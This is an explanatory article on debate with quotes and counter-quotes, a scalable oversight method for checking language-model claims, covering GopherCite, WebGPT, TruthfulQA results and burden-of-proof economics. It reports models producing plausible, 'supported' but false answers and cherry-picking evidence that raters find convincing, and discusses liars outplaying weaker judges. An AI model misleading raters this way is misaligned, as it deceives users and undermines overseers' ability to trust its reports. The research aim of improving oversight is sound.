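# Checking a language model's factual claims by debate with quotes and counter-quotes

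## From supporting quotes to opposing quotes

Debate with quotes and counter-quotes is a proposed method for checking the factual claims of language models. One model, the proponent, states a claim and supports it with a verbatim quote from a named source. A second model, the opponent, looks for reasons to reject the claim and answers with a counter-quote, a passage that refutes the claim or shows that the first quote is misleading. A judge who knows less than either model reads both sides and decides. The judge is a person in the original proposals, but another model can take the role.

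The method came out of work at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, between 2018 and 2022. The researcher Geoffrey Irving contributed to much of this work at both. The method is meant to help people supervise systems whose answers they often cannot check.

### Why people cannot simply check

Language models state falsehoods as fluently as truths. *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, DeepMind's model Gopher answered that it had hosted them in 1932, 1936 and 1980. Lake Placid did not host the 1936 games. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination, and anyone with an encyclopedia can catch this one in a minute.

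Many claims are harder to check. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give several reasons why a person's direct answer to a question may be wrong. Quick judgments are prone to bias. The question may require knowledge the person lacks. For example, whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law. Or the question may require more thinking than anyone has time for, such as how to design the best transit system for a city. They also expected the problem to grow, because a more advanced system can give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways nobody notices.

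This matters more because people's judgments also shape the models. Developers usually show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. After collecting many thousands of these comparisons, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the person would choose. The reward model can then score any new answer without taking up human time, and developers use a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. An error that raters never notice does not lower the score. Irving and Askell write that a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best.

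Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that try to get around this by letting people supervise AI systems on questions they could not judge unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) treats debate as one of these methods and describes their common aim as helping a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model.

### The debate game

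*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the evaluator. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

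The method assumes that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the three researchers stated as a claim to test. If so, an agent that has learned to play well will tell the truth, because a good opponent would expose a lie. Training then doesn't have to reward honesty directly, which is useful because nobody has a separate measure of it.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents can leave out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali if both are good at the game, because each will have picked the line of argument most likely to win. A judge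 who sees that line fail therefore has some evidence that the others would have failed too. This is how a short debate can stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments.

Irving and colleagues made this point precise with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H be a judge who can do only quick checks, and q a yes-or-no question. A judge working alone computes H(q). With one agent, the answer is yes if some argument x makes the judge say yes, written ∃x H(q, x). With two agents, the answer is yes only if there is an argument x such that the judge still says yes after every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for every", and each is believed to enlarge the set of questions the same judge can settle. If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, the set becomes the class PSPACE, which contains problems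 far beyond what the judge could solve or even verify alone. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it gives a reason to try debate with people but doesn't show that it works with them.

In the small accompanying experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were drawn at random, and 88.9% of the time when two agents that could see the whole image chose them. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one announced in advance.

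The agents in that experiment could choose pixels misleadingly but could not fake them, and this carries over to quotes. Irving and colleagues made it a general condition. When a question depends on something too big for the judge to read, the agents may reveal parts of it, such as a piece of a webpage, but debate works only if they cannot fake what they reveal. For example, a debate about a coin toss isn't useful if the judge never sees the coin.

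By 2019 quotes were the obvious candidate for evidence in debates about text. Irving and Askell suggested that experts debating physics before a layperson might quote a sentence or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a debate about quantum computing. If one debater gives a false definition of a technical term, the other points to the encyclopedia entry, the judge looks it up, and the debate is over. A liar therefore has to stay close to the truth, and the honest debater tries to narrow the dispute until it reaches a fact the judge can check.

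A quote that a judge can check is of little use if the judge does not understand the question it bears on. In informal trials, Irving and Askell had human debaters argue a question in theoretical computer science and allowed them to point to a snippet of a mathematical definition. The layperson judging the first debate misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater did not find out in time to correct the misunderstanding.

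Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already raised two doubts about debate in general. They questioned whether truth keeps its advantage when debaters make statements that aren't easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Quotes bear on the first doubt because they make more statements easy to check, but they do little to address the second.

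### GopherCite

In 2018 and 2019, no language model could take part competently in such a debate. DeepMind first built one side of it, which it announced in March 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers a question and attaches a single quote as evidence.

This approach was based on the idea that support is easier to judge than truth. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had made that argument a few months earlier about an OpenAI system that browsed the web and cited what it found. A rater who has to decide whether a technical or vague claim is true may not know where to begin. Judging whether particular sources support the claim is easier, and developers can write clear instructions for doing it, so raters agree with each other more often. The OpenAI team did not directly test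 how often their system hallucinated in long answers, because their raters had trouble spotting the subtle cases.

GopherCite started from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model then wrote a short answer followed by a quote from one of the pages, in a fixed format that let software confirm the quote's wording. Paid raters judged each answer together with its quote. They marked the answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were to mark it unsupported if they needed any further information or happened to know that the answer was false.

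Raters were told that the answers came from an untrustworthy model. They were to use only what was on the screen, without searching the web, and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. These instructions make ratings consistent, but they also mean that raters could reject a false answer with a good supporting quote only if they already knew it was false.

Menick and colleagues showed the unmodified Gopher a few worked examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and briefly trained it on those that raters judged good. They then trained a smaller reward model, with seven billion parameters, on 33,242 pairs of answers for which raters had marked their preference. They used this model to rerank answers, generating up to 64 candidates for each question and returning the one with the highest score. They also used its scores for reinforcement learning, which made the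 answering model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The team repeated the cycle of rating and retraining several times.

The reward model was given the question, the answer and the chosen quote, but not the document the quote came from, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers using the same material as the human raters. Neither the raters nor the reward model had access to what the quote left out, so a quote that misrepresented its source could score as high as one that represented it fairly.

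The tests used Natural Questions, a set of factual queries people typed into Google, and ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations from a Reddit forum. The team filtered both sets, for example by dropping ELI5 questions whose top human answer had no link, and noted that the remaining questions were probably easier to answer with a source. The table gives the share of answers that raters marked both plausible and supported.

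| System in Menick and colleagues' test | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Training on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with reranking | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |
| Human-written answer and evidence | 83.5% | no comparable rating |

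Reranking produced most of the improvement on the short factual questions, and adding reinforcement learning to it lowered the score. The combination did best on ELI5. With so few questions, the margin of error is about six or seven percentage points either way, and the gap between the best system and the human-written answers on Natural Questions is well within it.

GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to reply "I don't know", which it did if the best candidate's score fell below a threshold. Declining the 30% of questions with the lowest scores raised its share of plausible and supported answers to just over 90% on Natural Questions and just over 80% on ELI5.

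DeepMind's announcement described the 80% as how often participants found that GopherCite answered correctly and with satisfactory evidence. That description is generous, because participants rated whether answers were plausible and supported, and such answers can still be false. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview from July 2022, the host Daniel Filan asked how many of the plausible and supported answers were correct. Irving replied that the figures recorded human evaluations and that he didn't think the team had computed a good estimate of how many were correct, but he believed false answers among them were quite infrequent.

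### Supported and false

False answers were common on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite a popular misconception or a fiction as the answer. Menick and colleagues had two groups of raters judge the same GopherCite answers to these questions. One group saw each answer with its quote and, using the usual criteria, rated 59.3% of the answers as supported and plausible. The other group saw each answer without its quote, next to a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true and whether it was informative. They rated only 22.2% of the answers as both.

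Raters found 96.9% of the answers informative but only 22.4% truthful, so the shortfall was almost entirely in truthfulness. Another group of raters judged 59.3% of the same answers plausible and supported by a real quote, which means at least 36.9% of the answers were rated plausible and supported but not true. Learning to quote had not clearly made the model more truthful either, since plain Gopher, with a suitable prompt, scored 21.2% on the combined measure.

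Two of GopherCite's answers became well known. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page reporting that the company's slogan is "it gives you wings". Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, a Ray Bradbury novel in which the fireman Guy Montag has that job. Both quotes are genuine, and raters marked both answers as supported.

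Menick and colleagues thought the format itself made such errors more likely. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a model that must quote a source can find an excellent quote for the false answer but none for the true one. The system could do well when a misconception was common enough that people had written articles debunking it. For example, it correctly answered that people use all of their brain, quoting an article on the myth that they use a tenth of it.

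The Red Bull quote includes the word "slogan", so nothing was hidden from the raters. Their comments suggested that many of them knew the claims were not literally true, but their instructions had not covered advertising or fiction. Better instructions might fix a good part of this problem. Cherry-picking, which means choosing evidence that favours a claim and leaving out evidence that does not, is harder to fix because someone reading the quote cannot see the problem. The TruthfulQA figures show that answers can be "supported" far more often than they are true, but they are weak evidence about how often cherry-picking is the reason.

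### Quoting against the quote

Menick and colleagues named cherry-picking among the limits of their system. They gave the example of a study that looks convincing to a reader who does not know that several later studies failed to replicate it. A better wording check would not help, since the quotation is accurate and the rater, who may not look elsewhere, will accept it. Menick and colleagues suggested an adversarial agent, as in debate, that selects evidence against the claim and uses additional quotes to show that the first one is misleading.

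Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI had come to much the same view. They wrote that their training procedure encouraged models to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, and they saw early signs of this in their system's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models, and proposed training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

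In terms of the 2018 analogy, GopherCite has only one step. It requires only that some quote x convince the judge, and many false claims have such a quote. An opponent adds a second step, in which the claim must still convince the judge despite any counter-quote y the opponent can find.

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) took multiple-choice questions from English reading exams and assigned an agent to each of the four possible answers. Each agent picked sentences from the passage to persuade a judge to choose its answer. People who saw only the question and the options chose any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. This rose to 31.1% when they also saw one sentence that the most effective agent had picked to support that answer. For right answers, the rate rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. A single genuine quote therefore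 about doubled how often people chose a wrong answer, although it raised the rate for right answers by more percentage points.

Perez and colleagues then showed people the sentences picked for all four answers together. With the best agents, people reached 73.2% accuracy after reading about three sentences out of eighteen, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage. Most of the improvement over seeing no text did not require competition. When a simple program chose sentences for their similarity to the question, people scored 69.7%, a gain of about 17 points compared with roughly 21 for the best agents. The agents also never replied to one another in words, so the experiment tests the selection of opposing quotes, not argument over them.

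In the 2022 interview, Filan worried that GopherCite's training amounted to practice in confabulating convincing evidence. Irving answered that "there's no sense in which one quote is enough". The project had isolated the ability to produce one quote, and the next step in the larger plan was to allow several, with an opponent that could respond with different quotes. Filan connected this to another of Irving's projects, on red-teaming, in which one language model searched for questions that would make another misbehave. He asked whether one could also red-team the evidence by deliberately looking for ways in which a quote was confabulated or misleading, and Irving agreed that one could.

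Irving also explained to AXRP why someone interested in debate would begin with quotes. He pictured a debate as a tree of arguments, each resting on further arguments, that must end in facts the judge can check. If the only such facts are those that everybody already knows, there are too few of them, and debates on most interesting questions have nowhere to end. Quotes add to these facts because a judge can check a passage from a real document without having known it beforehand. On this view, GopherCite was a way of making more end points for debates. Irving said that his team had not yet built the full system, with long exchanges over many rounds.

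### An invented exchange

In the simplest version of the proposal, a single-quote protocol, each side may offer one quote. Suppose a user asks whether Supplement S prevents colds. The proponent claims that it halves the risk of catching a cold, and quotes a trial report in which 12 of the 100 people who took the supplement caught a cold, compared with 24 of the 100 who took a placebo. The quote is real, and 12% is half of 24%, so a rater following the GopherCite instructions would have good reason to mark the claim as supported. A reward model trained on such ratings would give it a high score.

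The opponent quotes a later and larger trial, in which 420 of 2,000 people who took the supplement caught a cold, compared with 440 of 2,000 who did not take it. That is 21% against 22%, a relative reduction of less than 5%. The opponent argues that the first trial was too small to establish an effect as large as the one it found. The judge can see why this argument is strong without knowing any medicine, though some statistics helps. The 95% confidence interval for the first trial runs from a reduction in risk of about 6% to one of about 73%. For the second trial, it runs from a reduction of about 15% to an increase of about 7%, and a halving of the risk is far outside that range.

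The judge would have accepted the claim on the first quote alone, but should reject it after reading both. That verdict is sound only if the two trials tested the same thing. If the people in the later trial took a tenth of the dose, the counter-quote is itself cherry-picked. The proponent can say so but can't show it, because it has already used its only quote.

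## Choosing claims and assigning the burden of proof

The claim about Supplement S suited an exchange of quotes because someone had run the trials and recorded the counts. Many claims have no such record, and some cannot be settled by any single passage. Anyone setting up the protocol therefore has to decide which claims to debate and which side loses when neither quotes anything decisive.

### What a quote can settle

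The easiest claims to check are facts that a single document states. For example, GopherCite produced the claim that the ancestors of the domestic goat came from western Asia, with a supporting quote from a page on the history of goats. A judge only has to read one sentence and decide whether to trust the page. An opponent needs a better source that names another place, so one turn each is usually enough.

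Claims containing "no", "all" or "only" are easier to refute than to support with quotes, because a single counterexample refutes them. Menick and colleagues gave the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To support it, a proponent would have to cover the occupations of every president, which is too much for a short quote. The opponent only has to show that one president did AI research. Menick and colleagues suggested counting such a claim as supported if an adversary fails to produce evidence against it.

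Sometimes a proponent finds a page that asserts the whole generalisation. GopherCite once answered that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, quoting a list of strawberry facts, and raters marked the answer as supported. The quote adds little support, since the list's writer had probably not checked every other fruit. An opponent could reply by quoting a description of the cashew, whose nut hangs below the fleshy part.

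Statistical claims are harder to settle with quotes. Menick and colleagues give the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". Whether the opponent quotes ten plant articles with the word or the proponent quotes ten without it, the quotes show almost nothing. If Wikipedia had 50,000 plant articles, the opponent would need to quote 15,000 that contain the word to refute the claim. Irving and colleagues described a way to settle a count by repeatedly splitting the collection into smaller parts, but it takes many turns.

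Work on court procedure suggests a simpler remedy, which is to sample the evidence at random. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that sees the most favourable evidence each party can produce with one that takes the average of a neutral sample, and finds neither better in general. For the foam claim, the neutral sample is clearly better, because the best article each side can find looks the same whether the true share is 5% or 60%. A program that checks a few hundred randomly chosen articles would test the claim better than any debate. Once someone publishes the count, the claim can be checked against a single document, and the two sides can argue about how the count was made.

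Informed people disagree on some questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and both sides can quote economists. Menick and colleagues considered it a special form of cherry-picking to present one view as the truth in such cases. They thought an adversary could help by pointing out that the claim is contentious, but that solving the problem properly would require both social and technical research. An exchange of quotes can show that people disagree but will seldom show who is right, so a proponent is better off making a narrower claim, such as one about what a particular survey of economists found.

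### When the opponent finds nothing

For the claim about presidents, everything depends on how much the opponent's silence tells the judge. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the exchange, and let d be the probability that the opponent finds a counterexample if one exists. If the claim is true, there is no counterexample and the opponent has nothing to quote. If the claim is false, the opponent still comes back empty-handed with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true after silence is

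p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If 700 of 1,000 claims are true (p = 0.7), an opponent with d = 0.9 refutes 270 of the 300 false claims and misses 30. That leaves 730 unanswered claims, of which 700, or about 96%, are true. An opponent with d = 0.3 refutes only 90 false claims and misses 210, so about 77% of the unanswered claims are true, and this opponent's silence raises the judge's confidence in a claim by seven percentage points.

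| Probability before the exchange | After silence, d = 0.3 | After silence, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 71% |
| 50% | 59% | 91% |
| 70% | 77% | 96% |

The opponent can succeed only if some document records a counterexample and the search finds it. If documents record counterexamples to only half of the false claims, an opponent that finds nine in ten of those has a d of 0.45, and its silence raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to about 81%. The careers of US presidents are so well documented that a thorough search would probably find any AI researcher among them. For the Red Bull claim there is almost nothing to find, so an opponent's silence is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

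The formula also assumes that the opponent never objects to a true claim. A real opponent sometimes will, and the judge then has to decide whether the counterexample is good.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses Gaskins's complaint about public arguments of the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Such an argument goes from bad to good as d rises from near zero to near one, and Irving and colleagues built a game in which it works. Two players, Alice and Bob, see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right, because he can see the entire picture. Irving and colleagues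 played this game only informally, and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing.

### Why competition might favour the truth

Debate is zero-sum, so an opponent that finds a counter-quote has a reason to use it. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and hoped that both agents would therefore tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The argument applies only when the players are roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger liar may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

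"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested the premise on a small scale with handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, trained on randomly chosen nonzero pixels and then left unchanged. Each debater named a digit, and the two took turns revealing nonzero pixels, three each in the six-pixel version. The judge then chose the named digit that better fitted those pixels. The debaters were not trained but planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment came close to testing ideal play. The scoring favoured the liar, who won an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

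| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names a digit first | Honest side wins, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the liar commit to one false digit helped the honest side a great deal. Without that commitment, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and could change the lie to fit the pixels already revealed. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest side won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

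In Irving and colleagues' debates about images of digits, the lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. They attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented an honest debater from showing that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Quotes have much the same limitation, because documents seldom record what didn't happen.

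This evidence for the premise is encouraging, but it is narrow because the debaters saw the whole image, could not misreport pixels, and played almost perfectly before a judge they could simulate. Training debaters is a further step, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

Economists had studied a similar situation for decades, with lawyers, lobbyists and sellers in place of AI agents. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the central result: if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known, then the whole truth comes out in the only equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts found that a shrewd judge who knows what evidence might exist and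 what each party wants may not need competition between the parties, because they can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. Competition is not enough in general for a naive or poorly informed judge, but it can make up for the judge's ignorance when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which is the case that matters for debate.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that the parties need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the judge knows only that they want different decisions. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives an example. A judge must work out the damages a defendant owes a claimant, a number from 1 to 1,000. The claimant wants a high number and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low number and can prove that any wrong number is wrong, but only one number per message. If the judge hears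 two messages from the defendant and none from the claimant, up to 998 possibilities can remain.

Now suppose that the claimant first names a number. The judge will accept it unless the defendant disproves it, and if the defendant does, the claimant gets the worst possible result. The claimant's best move is to name the true number, because the defendant would disprove a higher one and a lower one would cost the claimant money. The judge therefore learns more from one unsupported statement and one reply than from 500 proofs by the defendant alone. The statement helps because it gives the defendant something definite to attack, as the liar's digit did in the pixel game. For the same reason, a proponent should have to say that Supplement S halves the risk of a cold, rather than that it may help.

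Lipman calls the general rule "believe unless refuted", and it comes with a burden of proof. If a claim could be false without anyone being able to refute it, whoever makes it must give evidence up front. That evidence must be of a kind that would not exist if the claim were false. Suppose that people can show profits a firm has earned but cannot show that it has no others hidden. Nobody could disprove a claim of large hidden profits, so whoever makes that claim must produce the records. Someone who says the profits were small needs no evidence up front, because if that were false, somebody could show more.

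Lipman's rule gives a sensible result for quotes. Someone who claims that a president did AI research must quote something, while someone who claims that none did can wait for a reply. The claim that Red Bull gives people wings also needs evidence up front, and the company's slogan isn't enough, because it would exist whether or not the claim were true. A judge applying the rule would therefore reject GopherCite's answer without needing a counter-quote.

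To prove that the rule works, suppose the judge is about to settle on a false conclusion. Because the debaters want different things, at least one of them would prefer the judge to reach the true conclusion. That debater gets a turn, disproves the false claim and states the true one with the required evidence. Nobody can disprove the true claim, so it stands. The proof assumes that every debater has the same evidence and a turn to speak, that nobody can forge anything, and that evidence exists to refute any false claim that has met its burden of proof.

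If the debaters can show only a little evidence, the judge cannot avoid some mistakes. Lipman describes a model by Glazer and Rubinstein in which five considerations each favour one of two debaters, and the judge wants to know which debater most of them favour. The judge's best strategy is to treat the first debater's evidence as a claim about evidence not yet shown. For example, if the first debater shows that consideration 1 favours it, the judge could treat this as a claim that 2 and 3 do too, which the other debater can refute by showing that either 2 or 3 favours it instead. The best rule of this kind gives the wrong answer in three of the 32 possible cases. A judge in a single-quote protocol can similarly treat the first quoted trial of Supplement S as a claim that other good trials agree with it, and give heavy weight to a good trial that disagrees.

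### Quotes from the open web

The economists' assumption that nobody can forge evidence holds only in a limited sense online, because a quote check shows that a page contains certain words, and anybody can put up a page. An inaccurate page can therefore seem to disprove a true claim, which breaks the last step of Lipman's proof. Menick and colleagues saw no easy fix, since even Wikipedia has errors and no list of approved sources would cover every claim of interest. But unreliable evidence still has some value. Lipman notes that if people can forge deeds, a house deed proves that either the person named has owned a home or somebody has committed forgery. Similarly, a quoted source may be right or wrong, and the debaters can argue about which.

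Equal access to evidence is easier to approximate. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) point out that Milgrom and Roberts' conclusion follows easily when both parties can access all the evidence and submit it at little cost. Parties who know different things may succeed in hiding facts that hurt them. Two copies of one model using the same search engine have nearly equal access, but they are likely to miss the same documents, and competition between them cannot reveal documents that both have missed.

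The judge also cannot tell how hard each side has looked. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who cannot verify how much the two parties know. The arbitrator cannot assume that a party who shows nothing is hiding something, and so has to adjust the decision rule to how well informed each side is likely to be. The variable d accounts for this in the formula for silence.

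A zero-sum game gives the two sides opposed interests, but that alone doesn't ensure they reveal what they know. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies, each able to reveal how well its own drug works but not its rival's. Half the customers buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if they have good evidence that a drug works. If both companies reveal their results, each sells to 34% of customers. If neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one reveals its results, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so both withhold their results and customers learn less than they would if the companies formed a cartel. The problem disappears if each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works. Likewise, an opponent in a quote debate should attack the proponent's claim directly, not just argue for its own answer.

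Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out the other side with useless messages. That assumption is unrealistic when a person has ten minutes to read a debate, which is one argument for a strict limit on quotes. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges may keep believing a false statement they believed at the start.

### Verdicts and the default loser

If the judge can only say "true" or "false", a claim with poor evidence looks the same as a claim with strong evidence against it. Having four possible verdicts lets the judge distinguish these cases.

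| Verdict | When the judge should give it | Result for a proponent that stated the claim without qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The case for the claim still convinces the judge after the opponent's reply | Wins |
| Refuted | The opponent's evidence convinces the judge that the claim is false | Loses |
| Conflicting | Credible quotes point both ways and neither side can explain the other's away | Loses by less |
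| Not enough evidence | The quotes do not settle the matter, and silence does not settle it either | Loses by less |

Showing that a quote is misleading does not show that the claim is false. If the opponent had proved only that the first trial of Supplement S was badly run, the right verdict would have been "not enough evidence". The larger trial supports "refuted" because it measured the effect and found that it was far smaller than a halving.

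The smaller penalties discourage the opponent from settling for conflicting evidence instead of trying to refute the claim. On the open web it can find a page that contradicts almost anything, so if "conflicting" scored as well as "refuted", it would have little reason to look further. Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores for a related reason. A losing debater that cares only about winning may gamble on a misleading argument, but a score between −1 and 1 discourages gambles that would lower its score on average.

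The proponent also needs to be able to admit that it does not know the answer without being penalised. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission against an opponent that says the question has an answer. Otherwise an agent could win every debate by saying "nobody can know". Developers would notice if proponents declined to answer too often, but they might miss cases where a proponent should have declined and its opponent was too weak to point this out.

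The size of the penalty for a failed claim sets the standard of proof. Suppose the proponent gains 1 if the judge finds its claim supported, loses L after any other verdict, and gets 0 for declining to answer. It should make the claim only if its chance of success is above L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, similar to the "preponderance of evidence" standard in civil courts, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. With L = 9 the threshold is 90%.

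When neither side quotes anything decisive, the proponent should usually lose, because it chose the claim and in most cases is the side that could have found a supporting document if the claim were true. This rule covers facts that a document should state, statistical claims without a published count, and one-sided answers to disputed questions. The opponent should lose instead if only it could have produced a decisive quote, as with the claim about presidents, provided that its search was good enough.

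This choice also affects how hard the opponent looks for evidence. Demougin and Fluet describe a patient who sues a doctor with limited evidence of negligence. If the court will find against the doctor unless he answers, a careful doctor has a strong reason to bring his records, and silence justifies the finding against him. If the court will dismiss the case anyway, even a careful doctor has no reason to go to the expense, so his silence isn't evidence of negligence. Either arrangement can sustain itself, and Demougin and Fluet argue that burden-of-proof rules help by steering everyone towards the better one. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, likewise found that hearing two opposed parties works better than an investigation by an arbitrator who is, on average, as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof where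 it draws out the most information.

Demougin and Fluet's other solution is for the judge to announce during the hearing how the case will be decided if nobody adds anything. A debate could easily do the same. The judge would record a provisional verdict after the proponent's opening, and whichever side was losing would know that it had to answer.

If p is 0.7 for the claim about presidents and the judge wants to be 90% sure, the opponent's silence is enough only if d, the share of existing counterexamples the opponent finds, is at least about 74%. With d = 0.9 the judge can call the claim supported, but with d = 0.3 the verdict should be "not enough evidence". Developers can estimate d by giving the opponent false claims whose counterexamples they already know and counting how many it finds.

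## Checking that each quote is real and in context

Software can search the named source for a debater's quote to check that the words appear there. This check is dependable and takes little compute, but it only catches invented quotes. Many misleading quotes pass it, and a quote from the open web may still come from an unreliable page.

### Marking the quote and constraining it

The software first has to identify which words are the quote. GopherCite wrote each answer in a fixed pattern, with the claim in angle brackets, the source's title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets. Percent signs distinguished these brackets from ordinary punctuation.

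A language model writes from left to right, so this pattern makes it choose an answer before it chooses a quote. If c stands for the documents it has been given, then

P(answer, quote | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quote | answer, question, c).

Menick and colleagues point out that developers can supply a claim and let the model continue with evidence for it. In a debate, developers could look for counter-quotes the same way, by supplying the denial of the proponent's claim.

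The pattern also lets software control what the model writes. A model writes one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. GopherCite's software kept track of which part of the pattern the model had reached. It allowed any token inside the claim, but only tokens that continued the exact title of one of the documents inside the title. Inside the quote, it allowed only tokens that continued a passage in those documents, or the marker that closes the quote. Suppose the only relevant document contains "The trial enrolled 200 adults". A model that has written "The trial enrolled 200" can then add "adults" or close the quote, but it can't add "children".

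Without this constraint, the largest Gopher model still quoted word for word about 75% of the time after its brief training. The constraint prevents the remaining misquotes, but it doesn't ensure that the quotes support the answer. Menick and colleagues tried it on a Gopher model that had only seen a few worked examples, and raters marked 20.7% of its ELI5 answers as plausible and supported. When Gopher wrote only the answer and a simple program picked the passage closest to it in wording, the figure was 42.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second system also chose among eight attempts at each answer.

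The constraint software was a prototype, so Menick and colleagues also checked finished answers during reinforcement learning. They subtracted a penalty from the score if an answer broke the pattern, named a document the model had not been given, or contained a quote that differed from its source in more than capitalization.

### Matching afterwards

The other approach is to let the model write freely and then check its quotes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The debaters put their quotes between markers. A program searched the story for each quote, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled the quote "verified" or "unverified". The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail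 and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reused these labels for debates about whether a model's response contains an error.

Stripping punctuation prevents a genuine quote from failing the check because of a curly apostrophe, but it can also remove meaning. "No, patients improved" and "No patients improved" become identical. Deleting decimal points turns 1.5 into 15, and deleting minus signs turns a loss into a gain. Ignoring only typographical differences, such as the shape of quotation marks, would be safer.

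Matching quotes against the source after a debater writes them shows the judge when the debater has misquoted. But the judge also reads the false quote, and may remember it better than the label marking it as false. Replacing the quote with a note that it failed the check would avoid this.

A genuine quote can also fail the check because of errors in reading the source. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to anything. The corrected version traced every one of them to a reference in the papers' source files. The original audit had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces broke identifiers and fragments of tables looked like references to nonexistent works. A quote check that reads PDFs could reject genuine quotes for similar reasons, so the source should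 be checked again before a debater loses over a failed match.

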